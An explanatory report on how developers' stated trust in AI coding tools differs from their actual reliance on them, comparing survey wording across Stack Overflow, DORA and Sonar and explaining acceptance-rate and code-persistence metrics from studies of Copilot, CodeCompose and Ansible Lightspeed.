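# What developers say about trusting AI code and how far they rely on it

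## What is the difference between trusting AI code and relying on it?

AI coding tools use large language models to write or change software at a developer's request. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Yet in logged work sessions from open-source developers, AI tools wrote an average of 55.3% of the lines that went into the projects' saved history, according to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

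The two figures describe different groups of developers, and the second group had volunteered to have their sessions logged, so part of the contrast may come from who took part. But the first figure measures what developers believe, while the second measures what they do.

AI coding tools come in three main forms. Code completion suggests code in the editor as the developer types, and the developer accepts it with a key press. With a chat tool, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language, reads the answer and copies whatever code seems useful. A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out a request. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, more than 45% of the agents' actions were typed commands to the operating system, mostly for handling files and saving versions.

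Code from any of these tools usually enters a project through commits and pull requests. A commit is a set of changes that a developer or an agent saves to the project's history. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before someone merges it into the project.

### Attitude and behaviour

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation such as autopilots and industrial control systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. For code, trust is the belief that the tool's output will be good enough for one's purpose, and reliance is using that output, with or without checking it.

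Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A developer might have learned from experience that an assistant writes sound database queries (a belief), feel comfortable using it for that job (an attitude), and plan to use it for the next query (an intention). Whether she does use it also depends on other things, such as her workload and self-confidence. An operator may trust a machine and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A developer may also rely on code she doubts because she has a deadline.

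Trust also varies with the task. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who confidently uses a language model for boilerplate, meaning routine code that differs little between projects, but hesitates to let it write tests. On a survey question about AI output in general, this developer has to give one answer for both tasks.

Researchers on automation describe reliance with terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). "Use" means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. "Misuse" means that they rely on it too much, which can lead them to monitor it poorly, and the term doesn't imply malice. "Disuse" means that they neglect or underuse it, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. "Abuse" means that designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people doing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse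 with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

### Willingness, risk and the acceptance of suggestions

A second model of trust, now common in research on computer systems, began as a theory about people who work together. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) start with three qualities that one person perceives in another. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most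 before they know anything about the other party.

Together these produce trust, which Mayer and colleagues define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This willingness is closer to an intention than to the attitude described in automation research, but neither definition includes action. A person takes a risk only when they act on their trust, for instance when a manager hands an important account to an employee. In the model, people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive in the situation and act if the trust is greater. The result then changes how able, benevolent and honest the other party seems next time.

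How people weigh trust against risk bears directly on the survey puzzle. A developer with only modest trust in a tool may accept its code for a one-off chart but refuse it for a payment system. Mayer and colleagues also point out that people can cooperate without trust. If a powerful manager would punish any harm, or if there is no alternative, an employee may work smoothly with a distrusted colleague in a way that looks like trust to an outsider.

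Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, apply this model to coding tools. Ability is the capacity to produce correct, reliable code that suits the context. Benevolence is how vendors design the interaction so that the assistant seems supportive. Integrity covers the selection of training data and the safeguards against biased or insecure code. Benevolence and integrity fit less well than ability, since they describe choices by the vendor and its regulators more than the tool itself. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system at all, given that it has no intentions to betray. In developer surveys, "trust" mostly refers to ability, which applies to coding tools fairly well.

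Baltes and colleagues place the acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) late in the model, as an indicator of the tool's "observed outcome". A developer who notices that she has kept most of a month's suggestions may raise her estimate of the tool's ability, and her trust may rise with it. They cite an experiment in which a dashboard of developers' own acceptance rates for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helped them bring their expectations into line with what the tool could do. On this account, acceptance affects later trust, and earlier trust is only one of the causes of acceptance.

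Much software research has treated trusting AI code and relying on it as the same thing. Some articles with co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon equate trust with adoption of the tool or a high acceptance rate, and Baltes and colleagues note that these companies have a commercial interest in adoption. Papers that mention trust also rarely define it. Of 2,670 papers from leading software engineering venues between 2022 and 2024, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of those defined it, and one referred to an established model.

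Baltes and colleagues object to using acceptance as a measure of trust because acceptance changes with time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake, so it can rise when trust does not. They add that even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the tool deserved it. They are nearly as critical of questionnaires, because people filling them in are not exposed to the tool's mistakes at that moment. Behavioural measures can complement questionnaires and may work well for comparing two groups or two ways of presenting suggestions, but they do not capture trust itself, because a lack of money or alternatives can produce the same behaviour.

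Mayer and colleagues had already made a similar distinction between being willing to take a risk and taking one. They wanted to measure the first with surveys and the second by observing what people do, and they counted monitoring as a sign that a person was not taking a risk. By that rule, a developer risks little by accepting a suggestion and then testing every line, and much more by committing it unread, though an acceptance log records both the same way.

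Behavioural data is still useful. Whether faulty code ends up in a product depends on what developers do with it, regardless of how they feel about it, so their behaviour is more direct evidence on that question than their stated trust.

Baltes and colleagues also suggest why people might rely on tools that they do not much trust. Employers reward developers for finished tasks, while defects cause problems later, often for reviewers, security teams or users. By then the developer may have left the company. Code review and automated tests also make developers feel safer, so they come to trust the checking process instead of the assistant. Baltes and colleagues call this shift "trust laundering". In Mayer's terms, the perceived risk falls, so a little trust is enough for developers to act. Baltes and colleagues base this argument on how software teams work and do not measure how often it happens.

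### The four outcomes

Judging whether reliance is appropriate also requires an independent verdict on whether the code was right, which researchers call "ground truth". They may get it from hidden tests or from errors they planted themselves. Combining this verdict with the developer's decision gives four outcomes.

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
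| **Code is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance corresponds to misuse and under-reliance to disuse. The table is simplified, because developers can also edit the suggestions they accept. A developer who accepts a flawed suggestion as a draft and fixes it has not over-relied, but one who needlessly rewrites a correct suggestion after accepting it has under-relied.

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether a developer accepted the right suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 are correct, and she accepts 50, for an acceptance rate of 50%. If all 50 are correct, she has avoided over-reliance but passed up 10 correct suggestions. If the 50 include all 40 wrong ones, she has accepted every error and passed up 50 correct suggestions.

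Automation researchers measured the two kinds of error separately long before AI coding tools existed. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before deciding, they saw the answer from an automated aid, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew the figure. They answered wrongly in 27% of cases where the aid was wrong and in 13% of cases where it was right, and this tilt towards misuse appeared at every level of reliability. The 27% is an imperfect measure of misuse because it includes mistakes that people would have made without any aid. The same problem arises with code, because a developer might have written the same bug without the tool.

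In related experiments, participants answered before seeing the aid's verdict, then chose whether to earn rewards for their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of events, but the first set-up also measured answers to each photograph, while the second measured a single choice at the end. Code completion resembles the first set-up, because the suggestion usually appears before the developer has written her own version.

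### From suggestion to merged code

Relying on AI code involves several decisions. For example, a developer building a hotel booking site types the name of a function that should count the nights between two dates, and the completion tool shows six lines of code. She has not relied on them yet, but analysts include the suggestion in the total they use to calculate her acceptance rate.

A developer presses a key to accept the lines an AI suggests. This is the earliest sign of reliance, but it is ambiguous. She may have judged the code correct, or she may only want it in the file to read it properly.

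Next, the developer **edits** the lines. She renames a variable and changes how the function handles an empty date. Researchers can measure these changes by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They can also use a persistence rate, the share of accepted suggestions that remain unchanged or mostly unchanged after a set time. An edit may fix a fault or just suit her taste.

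A coding agent would have changed these early stages. It writes straight into the files, often with no separate suggestion to accept, and the developer approves its actions or looks over the result. One decision can then cover much more code. In a random sample of 790 commits by the agent Claude Code, the median commit added 70 lines, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub.

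When the function is **committed**, it becomes part of the project's history. Across the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, 59.4% of the code that agents produced was committed. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything that the developer committed. They caution that the higher share could mean better-targeted code or less scrutiny from the developer. Attitudes are usually hard to infer from behaviour for this reason. Counting AI-written lines requires provenance, a record of whether a person or a tool wrote each line, which an ordinary commit does not contain. Claude Code marks its commits by default, but a completion accepted in an editor normally leaves no mark.

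The developer then opens a pull request. A colleague **reviews** the code, and automated tests run. If the colleague approves, the function is **merged** into the shared project. By now at least two people have relied on it, each perhaps assuming the other had checked it, and the colleague may not know that a tool wrote it.

Months later the function may be **changed** again, perhaps because it miscounts the nights when the clocks go back, or because the hotel has started to rent rooms by the hour, in which case the code was never at fault. Researchers use "code survival" both for the share of AI-written code that developers keep at commit and for the time that merged code goes unmodified. Long survival in the second sense is weak evidence of quality, because the code may contain bugs that nobody has noticed.

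## What do developers say when asked whether they trust AI code?

Very few developers say they trust AI code completely. Most give a qualified answer, and the headline percentage depends heavily on how the survey's publisher groups those answers. Stack Overflow reported that 33% of developers trusted AI output in 2025 and that more than 87% did in 2026. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software teams, found in 2025 that 30% had little or no trust in it. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reported in the same year that 96% did not "fully" trust AI code. Comparing the surveys' questions and answer options resolves much of the disagreement between these figures.

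### Stack Overflow from 2023 to 2025

Stack Overflow surveys developers every year and first asked about AI tools in 2023. The share of respondents using them rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In those years, Stack Overflow also asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of the tools' output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust".

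According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 43% of developers surveyed in 2024 trusted the output of AI tools and 31% distrusted it. In the 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people from 177 countries, trust fell to 33% and distrust rose to 46%, and only 3% said they highly trusted the output.

The drop in trust was probably real, at least among the people who answered, although Stack Overflow later wrote that the 2025 survey had introduced a neutral answer, which would make the two years harder to compare. The 2024 figures for trust and distrust add up to only 74%, so 26% of respondents must have given some other answer that year too, compared with 21% in 2025. A new neutral answer should also have reduced both trust and distrust, but distrust grew by 15 points. In a separate question, the share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from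 72.0% to 59.7%, and the unfavourable share rose from 6.4% to 20.4%.

Several other figures for 2025 circulate. The most common is 29%, from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports that trust fell "from 40% in previous years to just 29%" but doesn't show how the figure was calculated. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes both 29% and 33% without reconciling them. The 29% may count only people who "somewhat" trusted the output, since subtracting the 3% with high trust from 33% leaves about 30%. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, gave the figure as about 30% in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*.

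The 31% appears in the 2026 results as the share who had trusted AI the year before. It may be another version of the "somewhat trust" figure, or it may be a mistake, because 31% is also the share who *distrusted* AI in 2024 (Stack Overflow press release, 2025). The total for trust that corresponds to the 46% distrust figure is 33%.

The same release gives a much higher figure for distrust, reporting that 75.3% of users "said they don't trust AI answers". That figure comes from a question about why developers would still ask another person for help in a future where AI can do most coding tasks. In its blog post, Stack Overflow describes the answer differently, as asking someone *when* they don't trust what the AI has told them. A developer who trusts AI nearly all the time could truthfully choose that reason, so the 75.3% doesn't measure how many developers distrust AI now.

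### The conditional answers of 2026

Stack Overflow (2026) replaced the scale with a set of statements. Respondents picked one to describe how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". The survey received 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 included an answer to this question.

| Answer, shortened | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it if the output is easy to verify | 48.0% | 6,872 |
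| Trusts it for many tasks, except important decisions | 16.3% | 2,329 |
| Trusts it only where the risk is low | 16.3% | 2,326 |
| Does not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% | 1,754 |
| Trusts it for many tasks, important decisions among them | 6.6% | 949 |
| Unsure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% | 74 |

Four of the survey's answers begin with "I trust it". In total, 12,476 people, or 87.2%, chose one of them, and Stack Overflow described this group as having "some level of trust". The total is correct, but it combines developers who would let AI do only low-risk work with those who would use it for important decisions.

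The same 14,304 answers support quite different headlines:

| Grouping | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust under any condition | 87.2% |
| Trust for many tasks, with or without important decisions | 22.9% |
| Trust for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Trust for low-risk tasks only, or not for most tasks | 28.5% |
| Any answer that limits or withholds trust | 92.8% |

It would be as accurate to report that 93% of developers limit or withhold their trust as to report that 87% have some.

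How much trust the answers show depends on how one reads the 48% who trust the output when they can easily verify it. Trust as Mayer and colleagues define it does not depend on being able to monitor the other party, so a developer who accepts code only because she can check it is mostly trusting the check. On that reading, nearly half the respondents did not say that they trust the tool at all. But some of them may have meant that their trust varies with the task, since a chart or a page layout is easy to verify at a glance and they might think AI is good at such jobs. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these two meanings.

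Stack Overflow's commentary makes the answer even less clear by saying that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", because the statement those people chose didn't mention risk. Low-risk work was a separate answer, which 16.3% picked. Developers had to choose one statement even if they agreed with several, so the 16.3% doesn't measure how many would keep AI away from risky work.

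For similar reasons, the rise from 31% (or 33%) to 87% doesn't show that developers' attitudes changed. A developer who finds that AI code often contains small mistakes, which she catches by running her tests, might have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 she could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and be counted as trusting AI code without having changed her mind. The 2026 question also dropped the word "accuracy" and added AI agents.

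Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes changed much less, and so did the answers. Favourable views went from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, and unfavourable ones from 20.4% to 21.5%. Developers can like a tool without trusting it, but if trust had nearly tripled in a year, favourable views should have risen more. Trust may well have risen in 2026, since the tools had improved. If Stack Overflow keeps the wording of its new trust question, it can compare future answers with those from 2026.

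### DORA and the middle of the scale

DORA's survey covers a wider range of jobs, from developers to product managers. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals took part between 13 June and 21 July 2025 for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). The trust question, printed in DORA's *Survey Questions*, was "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work?" and covered the previous three months. Respondents could answer "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" or "a great deal". They could report an absence of trust but not active distrust, which Stack Overflow's old scale included.

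Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, reports that 4% of developers trusted the output a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all. That leaves about 46% who trusted it "somewhat", by far the largest group, which headlines mostly omit.

The 2024 figures caused more confusion. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that 39.2% of respondents trusted AI "a little" or "not at all" and 87.9% trusted it "somewhat" or more, which adds up to 127.1%. In the original report, DORA (2024), the 87.9% covers everyone with any trust, including the 27.3% who said "a little". The 39.2% also includes that 27.3%, along with the 11.9% who had no trust.

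The mistake matters because TechTarget compares the 87.9% with 70% for 2025, which makes trust appear to have fallen by 18 points. The 70% excludes people who answered "a little", so the two figures aren't comparable. DeBellis and Storer (2024), in *DORA Report Preview*, report that 24% trusted AI code a lot or a great deal in 2024. With that figure, we can compare the two years on the same basis by using subtraction to find the "somewhat" group for each.

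| Trust in AI output | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A lot or a great deal | 24% | 24% |
| Somewhat | about 37% | about 46% |
| A little | 27.3% | 23% |
| Not at all | 11.9% | 7% |

The share who trusted AI at least somewhat rose from about 61% to 70%. The share with strong trust stayed the same, while fewer people reported little or no trust and more chose the middle of the scale. Over roughly the same period, Stack Overflow recorded a sharp fall in trust.

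Part of the rise may again come from the wording. The earlier question, in another edition of DORA's *Survey Questions*, was about the quality of "AI-generated code" in development work. By 2025 it was about AI output at work in general, and the same questionnaire listed uses such as note taking, calendar management and email. A developer who has had good meeting summaries from AI could now give a higher answer without trusting AI code any more than before. DORA's own summary, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025), does not mention the change and describes the 30% as having little or no trust in "the code generated by AI". Press reports have simplified the results in a different way. Crouse (2024), in *AI and Platform Engineering Are Transforming DevOps, Finds Google's DORA Report*, writes that 39.2% "don't trust AI", although most of those people said they trusted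 it a little.

DORA also asked the same respondents how much they relied on AI. Salva finds a "trust paradox" in the answers, with 65% relying on AI heavily and only 24% trusting it a lot or a great deal. Most of that gap comes from counting the middle answer for reliance but not for trust. The 65% includes 37% who reported a "moderate amount" of reliance, while the 24% excludes those who trust AI "somewhat". If the middle answers are counted for both, 65% rely on AI and 70% trust it. If they are left out, the figures are 28% and 24%. The two middle answers may not mean quite the same thing, though, and the totals don't show whether the people who rely on AI are the same ones who trust it.

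DORA's researchers had already suggested in 2024 why low trust and wide use might go together. Several interviewees expected to adjust AI code before using it, and one said their company had enough layers of checking not to worry about pasted code. Mostly correct code can be useful to a team that checks and adjusts it. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that "100% trust in AI would be wrong". The 2025 figures appear to be DORA's latest on trust, since *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) still presented the 2025 research.

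### "Fully" and "always"

The two most quoted figures on this subject come from Sonar's October 2025 survey. Its 1,149 respondents were technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Of these, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, and 48% said they always checked it before committing. These answers suggest that about half of developers doubt AI code but sometimes commit it without checking.

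Both numbers depend on the word "fully", which sets a standard that hardly any code meets, including code written by people. That is why teams test and review each other's work. Only 4% of developers accepted the word, and the other 96% includes both those who think AI code is nearly always right and those who think it is nearly always wrong.

That 4% is close to the share who chose the top of the scale in other surveys. In 2025, 3% of Stack Overflow's respondents highly trusted AI output and 4% of DORA's trusted it a great deal. Sonar's figure looks far more alarming because Stack Overflow and DORA set a lower threshold for trust when they announced their results. With Sonar's threshold, they could have announced that 97% and 96%, respectively, did not highly trust AI.

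"Always" works in the opposite direction, lowering the share of developers counted as checking AI code. A developer who checks every substantial change but once committed a corrected typo unread falls into the other 52%, along with anyone who never checks. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show how much AI code goes in unchecked, or whether skipping a check was unreasonable in a given case. "Checking" could also mean a quick read or a full run of the tests. Together, the two words make the gap between distrust and checking look wider than it would with milder wording.

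Press coverage has tended to drop the word "fully" from "fully trust". BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* says that 96% "do not trust that it's functionally correct", and Hanford's (2026) headline, *96 Percent of Developers Don't Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?*, makes the same change. Without "fully", developers who have some doubt are reported as having no trust.

Sonar has a commercial reason to prefer a large number, because companies that distrust AI code have more need of products that check it. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to examine Sonar's choice of question and headline. Qodo, which also sells code review tools, reported that 76% of developers "don't entirely trust" AI code, according to EMARKETER's *AI boosts code speed and quality, yet doubts persist*. Qodo's "entirely" and Sonar's "fully" mean much the same, yet the results are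 20 points apart. Different samples or answer options could explain the gap, and neither percentage should be treated as a fixed fact about developers.

### Questionnaires with several items

A single question leaves respondents to decide what "trust" means. Psychologists often use several statements instead, each covering a different aspect of trust. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) asked 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, to rate six statements about GitHub Copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from an earlier study of students, which had adapted them from a questionnaire on trust in automation.

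The students answered near the start of an 80-minute lecture, at the end of it, and again after a 10-day project. In the lecture, the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot (including its mistakes) and gave them a short task to do with it. In the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a code editor of roughly 23,500 lines that comes with Python. About half of the students had never used Copilot before.

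| Statement, shortened | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
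| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Agreement with "Overall, I trust it" rose by 0.19 points over the whole period, with no statistically significant change at either step, so a survey with only that question would have shown little change. Confidence in predicting Copilot's behaviour rose by 1.24 points, mostly during the lecture. Three changes were significant: predictability and preference after the lecture, and the comparison with a competent person after the project.

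A combined score would hide this. The average of the six items rose from 2.71 to 3.16, but about two thirds of the increase came from predictability and preference, neither of which measures belief that the code will be right. For example, a student can predict Copilot's behaviour fairly well after learning that it usually fails to find the correct file in a large project.

The item about believing output without being sure it is correct is the closest to the research definitions of trust, because it includes the uncertainty that Lee and See consider essential. In the final survey, students gave it 2.55, the lowest score of the six items, but gave "I trust its output" 3.31. Many of them seem to have thought that they could trust output and still check it. That fits the 2026 Stack Overflow result, in which respondents most often said they trusted AI output when they could verify it.

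Shah and colleagues also asked the students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49.3% said it had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. After the project, 39.4% said it had increased and 36.6% said it had decreased, even though the average score on all six statements had risen since the lecture. An average can rise while many individual scores fall, and people may also misremember how much they trusted a tool ten days earlier.

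Students whose trust in Copilot rose and those whose trust fell gave overlapping reasons. After the project, more than a third of students wrote that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. This point appeared in 54% of answers from students whose trust had fallen and 29% of answers from students whose trust had risen. One student described giving Copilot the entire code base and still having to find the right file alone.

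A longer questionnaire can still produce biased answers. Shah and colleagues point out that an instructor who introduces a tool may seem to endorse it, and that asking people about their trust can change how they think about it. All the students attended the same lecture, so the study had no comparison group. Shah and colleagues also measured only attitudes and deliberately left out acceptance rates.

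### Who answers, and what they are willing to say

None of these groups is a random sample of developers. People choose to take Stack Overflow's survey, and many presumably hear of it because they use the site. In 2025, 35% of respondents said they sometimes visited the site after problems with AI answers. Developers who rarely have such problems have less reason to visit and may be missing from the results, which would make distrust look more common than it is.

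Missing answers from people who avoid AI could push the figures the other way. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question, and only 74 of those chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", but in 2025, 16.2% of respondents said they neither used AI tools nor planned to. People who avoid AI may have skipped the 2026 question, or Stack Overflow may not have shown it to them. If they avoid AI because they distrust it, their absence raises the 87%.

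A large sample doesn't solve this problem. If the 14,304 developers had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 48% would be less than one percentage point. The mix of respondents can affect the result by more than that. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, against 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. At those rates, if Indians replaced Americans in a tenth of a survey's sample, reported trust would rise by almost three points without anyone changing their opinion. The make-up of Stack Overflow's sample does change. For example, the share of respondents who worked alone as freelancers or sole proprietors rose from about 4% in 2025 to more than 10% in 2026.

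Surveys of different communities sometimes agree. In the 2025 developer survey for Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, 45% of 1,095 respondents said they distrusted AI output, close to the 46% in Stack Overflow's survey that year. Of the Solidity respondents, 88% used AI tools at least monthly. Both surveys relied on volunteers, but the Solidity respondents had a narrower speciality and a different reason for taking part. The similar results therefore give some support to the idea that a large minority of developers actively distrusted AI output in 2025.

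Respondents may also give the answer that sounds best. Checking code before committing it is a basic professional norm, and some developers who skip it will not want to say so, even anonymously. The respondents also included managers, who have their own reasons to describe their teams as careful. Sonar's 48% may therefore overstate how many people always check their code. It is also a poor measure of how much checking goes on, because it leaves out people who check often but not always.

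Some developers also face pressure to sound enthusiastic about AI. One engineer told DORA's interviewers in 2024 that skill with AI was becoming "the new bar for entry", and others expected to be left behind without it. A developer who feels this pressure might overstate her trust in a survey she thinks her employer could see, but she might understate it among experienced colleagues who pride themselves on their scepticism. The bias probably runs in different directions in different workplaces, which makes it hard to correct for in a survey that covers thousands of them.

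## What do acceptance rates and later edits of code completions measure?

Editors can log every code completion that a developer accepts or rejects, so toolmakers have far more data on acceptance than on trust. An acceptance rate measures how often developers found a suggestion worth inserting, and later edits show how much of it they kept. Both depend heavily on when a tool shows suggestions and how long those suggestions are. Neither measures trust or shows whether the code was correct.

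### The completion funnel

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub defined many of the measures that toolmakers still use. They wanted to know whether Copilot's usage logs could predict how productive developers felt.

The logs record a series of stages, with fewer suggestions left at each one. The first is an opportunity, a moment when the software's rules allow a completion, for example because the cursor isn't in the middle of a word. Copilot then requests a completion from the language model but drops the request if the developer has moved on before the answer arrives. Otherwise it shows the suggestion, which the developer accepts or ignores. After 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, the software checks whether the accepted text is still in the file, unchanged or mostly unchanged.

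Over four weeks in early 2022, the average developer in the study had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 382 of the 504 were mostly unchanged, including 241 that were exactly as Copilot had written them. Three ratios summarise the later stages:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ shown |
| Persistence rate | unchanged after a set time ÷ accepted |
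| Fuzzy persistence rate | mostly unchanged after a set time ÷ accepted |

The overall acceptance rate was 27%. The two persistence rates leave out everything that developers turned down. If a developer accepts 2 suggestions out of 100 and keeps both, the persistence rate is 100%. Averaged across developers, the rates fell over time as follows:

| Time after acceptance | Persistence | Fuzzy persistence |
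|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 120 seconds | 56% | 80% |
| 300 seconds | 51% | 77% |
| 600 seconds | 46% | 76% |

Developers heavily changed or deleted 14% of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, and only another 10% over the next nine and a half minutes. Many of the early changes probably came from people who accepted code to look at it properly. These percentages describe a 2022 model and shouldn't be applied to current tools, but the formulas are still used.

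### When is a suggestion "mostly unchanged"?

Ziegler and colleagues counted a suggestion as mostly unchanged if the edit distance was under 33%, taken here as a share of the suggestion's length. Suppose Copilot completes the hotel booking function with this line of Python:

`return (end - start).days + 1`

The line has 29 characters and a bug. For a guest who arrives on 1 June and leaves on 3 June, it counts three nights instead of two. The developer could respond in several ways:

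| Response | Resulting line | Edit distance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | `return (end - start).days + 1` | 0 (0%) | Unchanged |
| Fixes the bug | `return (end - start).days` | 4 (14%) | Mostly unchanged |
| Only renames the variables | `return (check_out - check_in).days + 1` | 16 (55%) | Heavily changed |

Fixing the bug takes four deletions, counting the spaces. Renaming takes sixteen edits, eight for each name. Changing `end` to `check_out` keeps only the "e" and takes two substitutions and six insertions. Changing `start` to `check_in` keeps no letters and takes five substitutions and three insertions.

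Edit distance measures how much text a developer changed, which is a poor guide to how wrong the text was. The bug that the developer never noticed gets the best score, while the renaming gets the worst, although it only makes the line easier to read. The score also depends on the suggestion's length. The same renaming in a 300-character suggestion would come to about 5% and count as mostly unchanged.

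### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview to ask how productive they felt. They report 2,631 survey responses in their introduction but analyze only the 2,047 they could match to usage logs. The main correlation covers 1,780 of these developers.

In the survey, people rated how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score. None of the statements mentions trust. The closest is that the developer's code is better with Copilot than it would have been without it.

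Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the productivity score of all the measures, at 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score between developers. The persistence rates correlated much more weakly, at between 0 and 0.07. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who suggest that a rough template the developer has to rework may help more than a perfect line that only saves a few keystrokes.

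The denominator explains much of the contrast. When the researchers divided mostly unchanged suggestions by all suggestions *shown*, the correlation was as high as 0.23, almost the same as for acceptance. Developers who accepted a larger share of suggestions tended to feel more productive, and knowing how much of the accepted code they kept added little information about how productive they felt.

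The study doesn't show that accepting more suggestions makes anyone more productive. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a developer whose faulty tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident. They also distinguish feeling productive from being productive, and cite an earlier experiment in which developers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

### Why acceptance rates differ between tools

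*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeCompose, an internal completion tool at Meta that suggested one line at a time. About 16,000 developers saw 4.5 million suggestions and accepted 22% of them.

That total includes only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that developers had a chance to read them. A rule like this can change the acceptance rate considerably. Suppose a tool shows a developer 1,000 suggestions, but 200 disappear too soon to count because she keeps typing. If she accepts 176 of the other 800, her acceptance rate is 22% under Meta's rule but 17.6% if every suggestion counts.

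Murali and colleagues also found that accepted CodeCompose suggestions supplied 8% of the characters that developers entered, leaving out large copy-pastes and similar changes. This share doesn't always rise with the acceptance rate. Rust developers accepted only 17% of suggestions, the lowest rate of any language, but got 9% of their code from CodeCompose. Python developers accepted 22% and got 8%.

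A low acceptance rate is compatible with a good opinion of the tool. Developers turned down nearly four in five suggestions, but most seem to have liked the tool. Fewer than 1% of engineers switched it off, and only 6 of the 70 who commented in an internal forum were unfavourable, though some may have been reluctant to criticise a colleague's product.

A much higher rate comes from Ansible Lightspeed, a service from Red Hat and IBM for Ansible, a language for automating IT systems. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, found that users accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, which were about six lines long on average. They then checked what users did with the code:

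| What the user did | Suggestions | Share of all shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it | 21,161 | 34.1% |
| Accepted it and made no edits | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted it and edited less than half | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted it and edited half or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted it, made small edits but changed the module | 306 | 0.5% |
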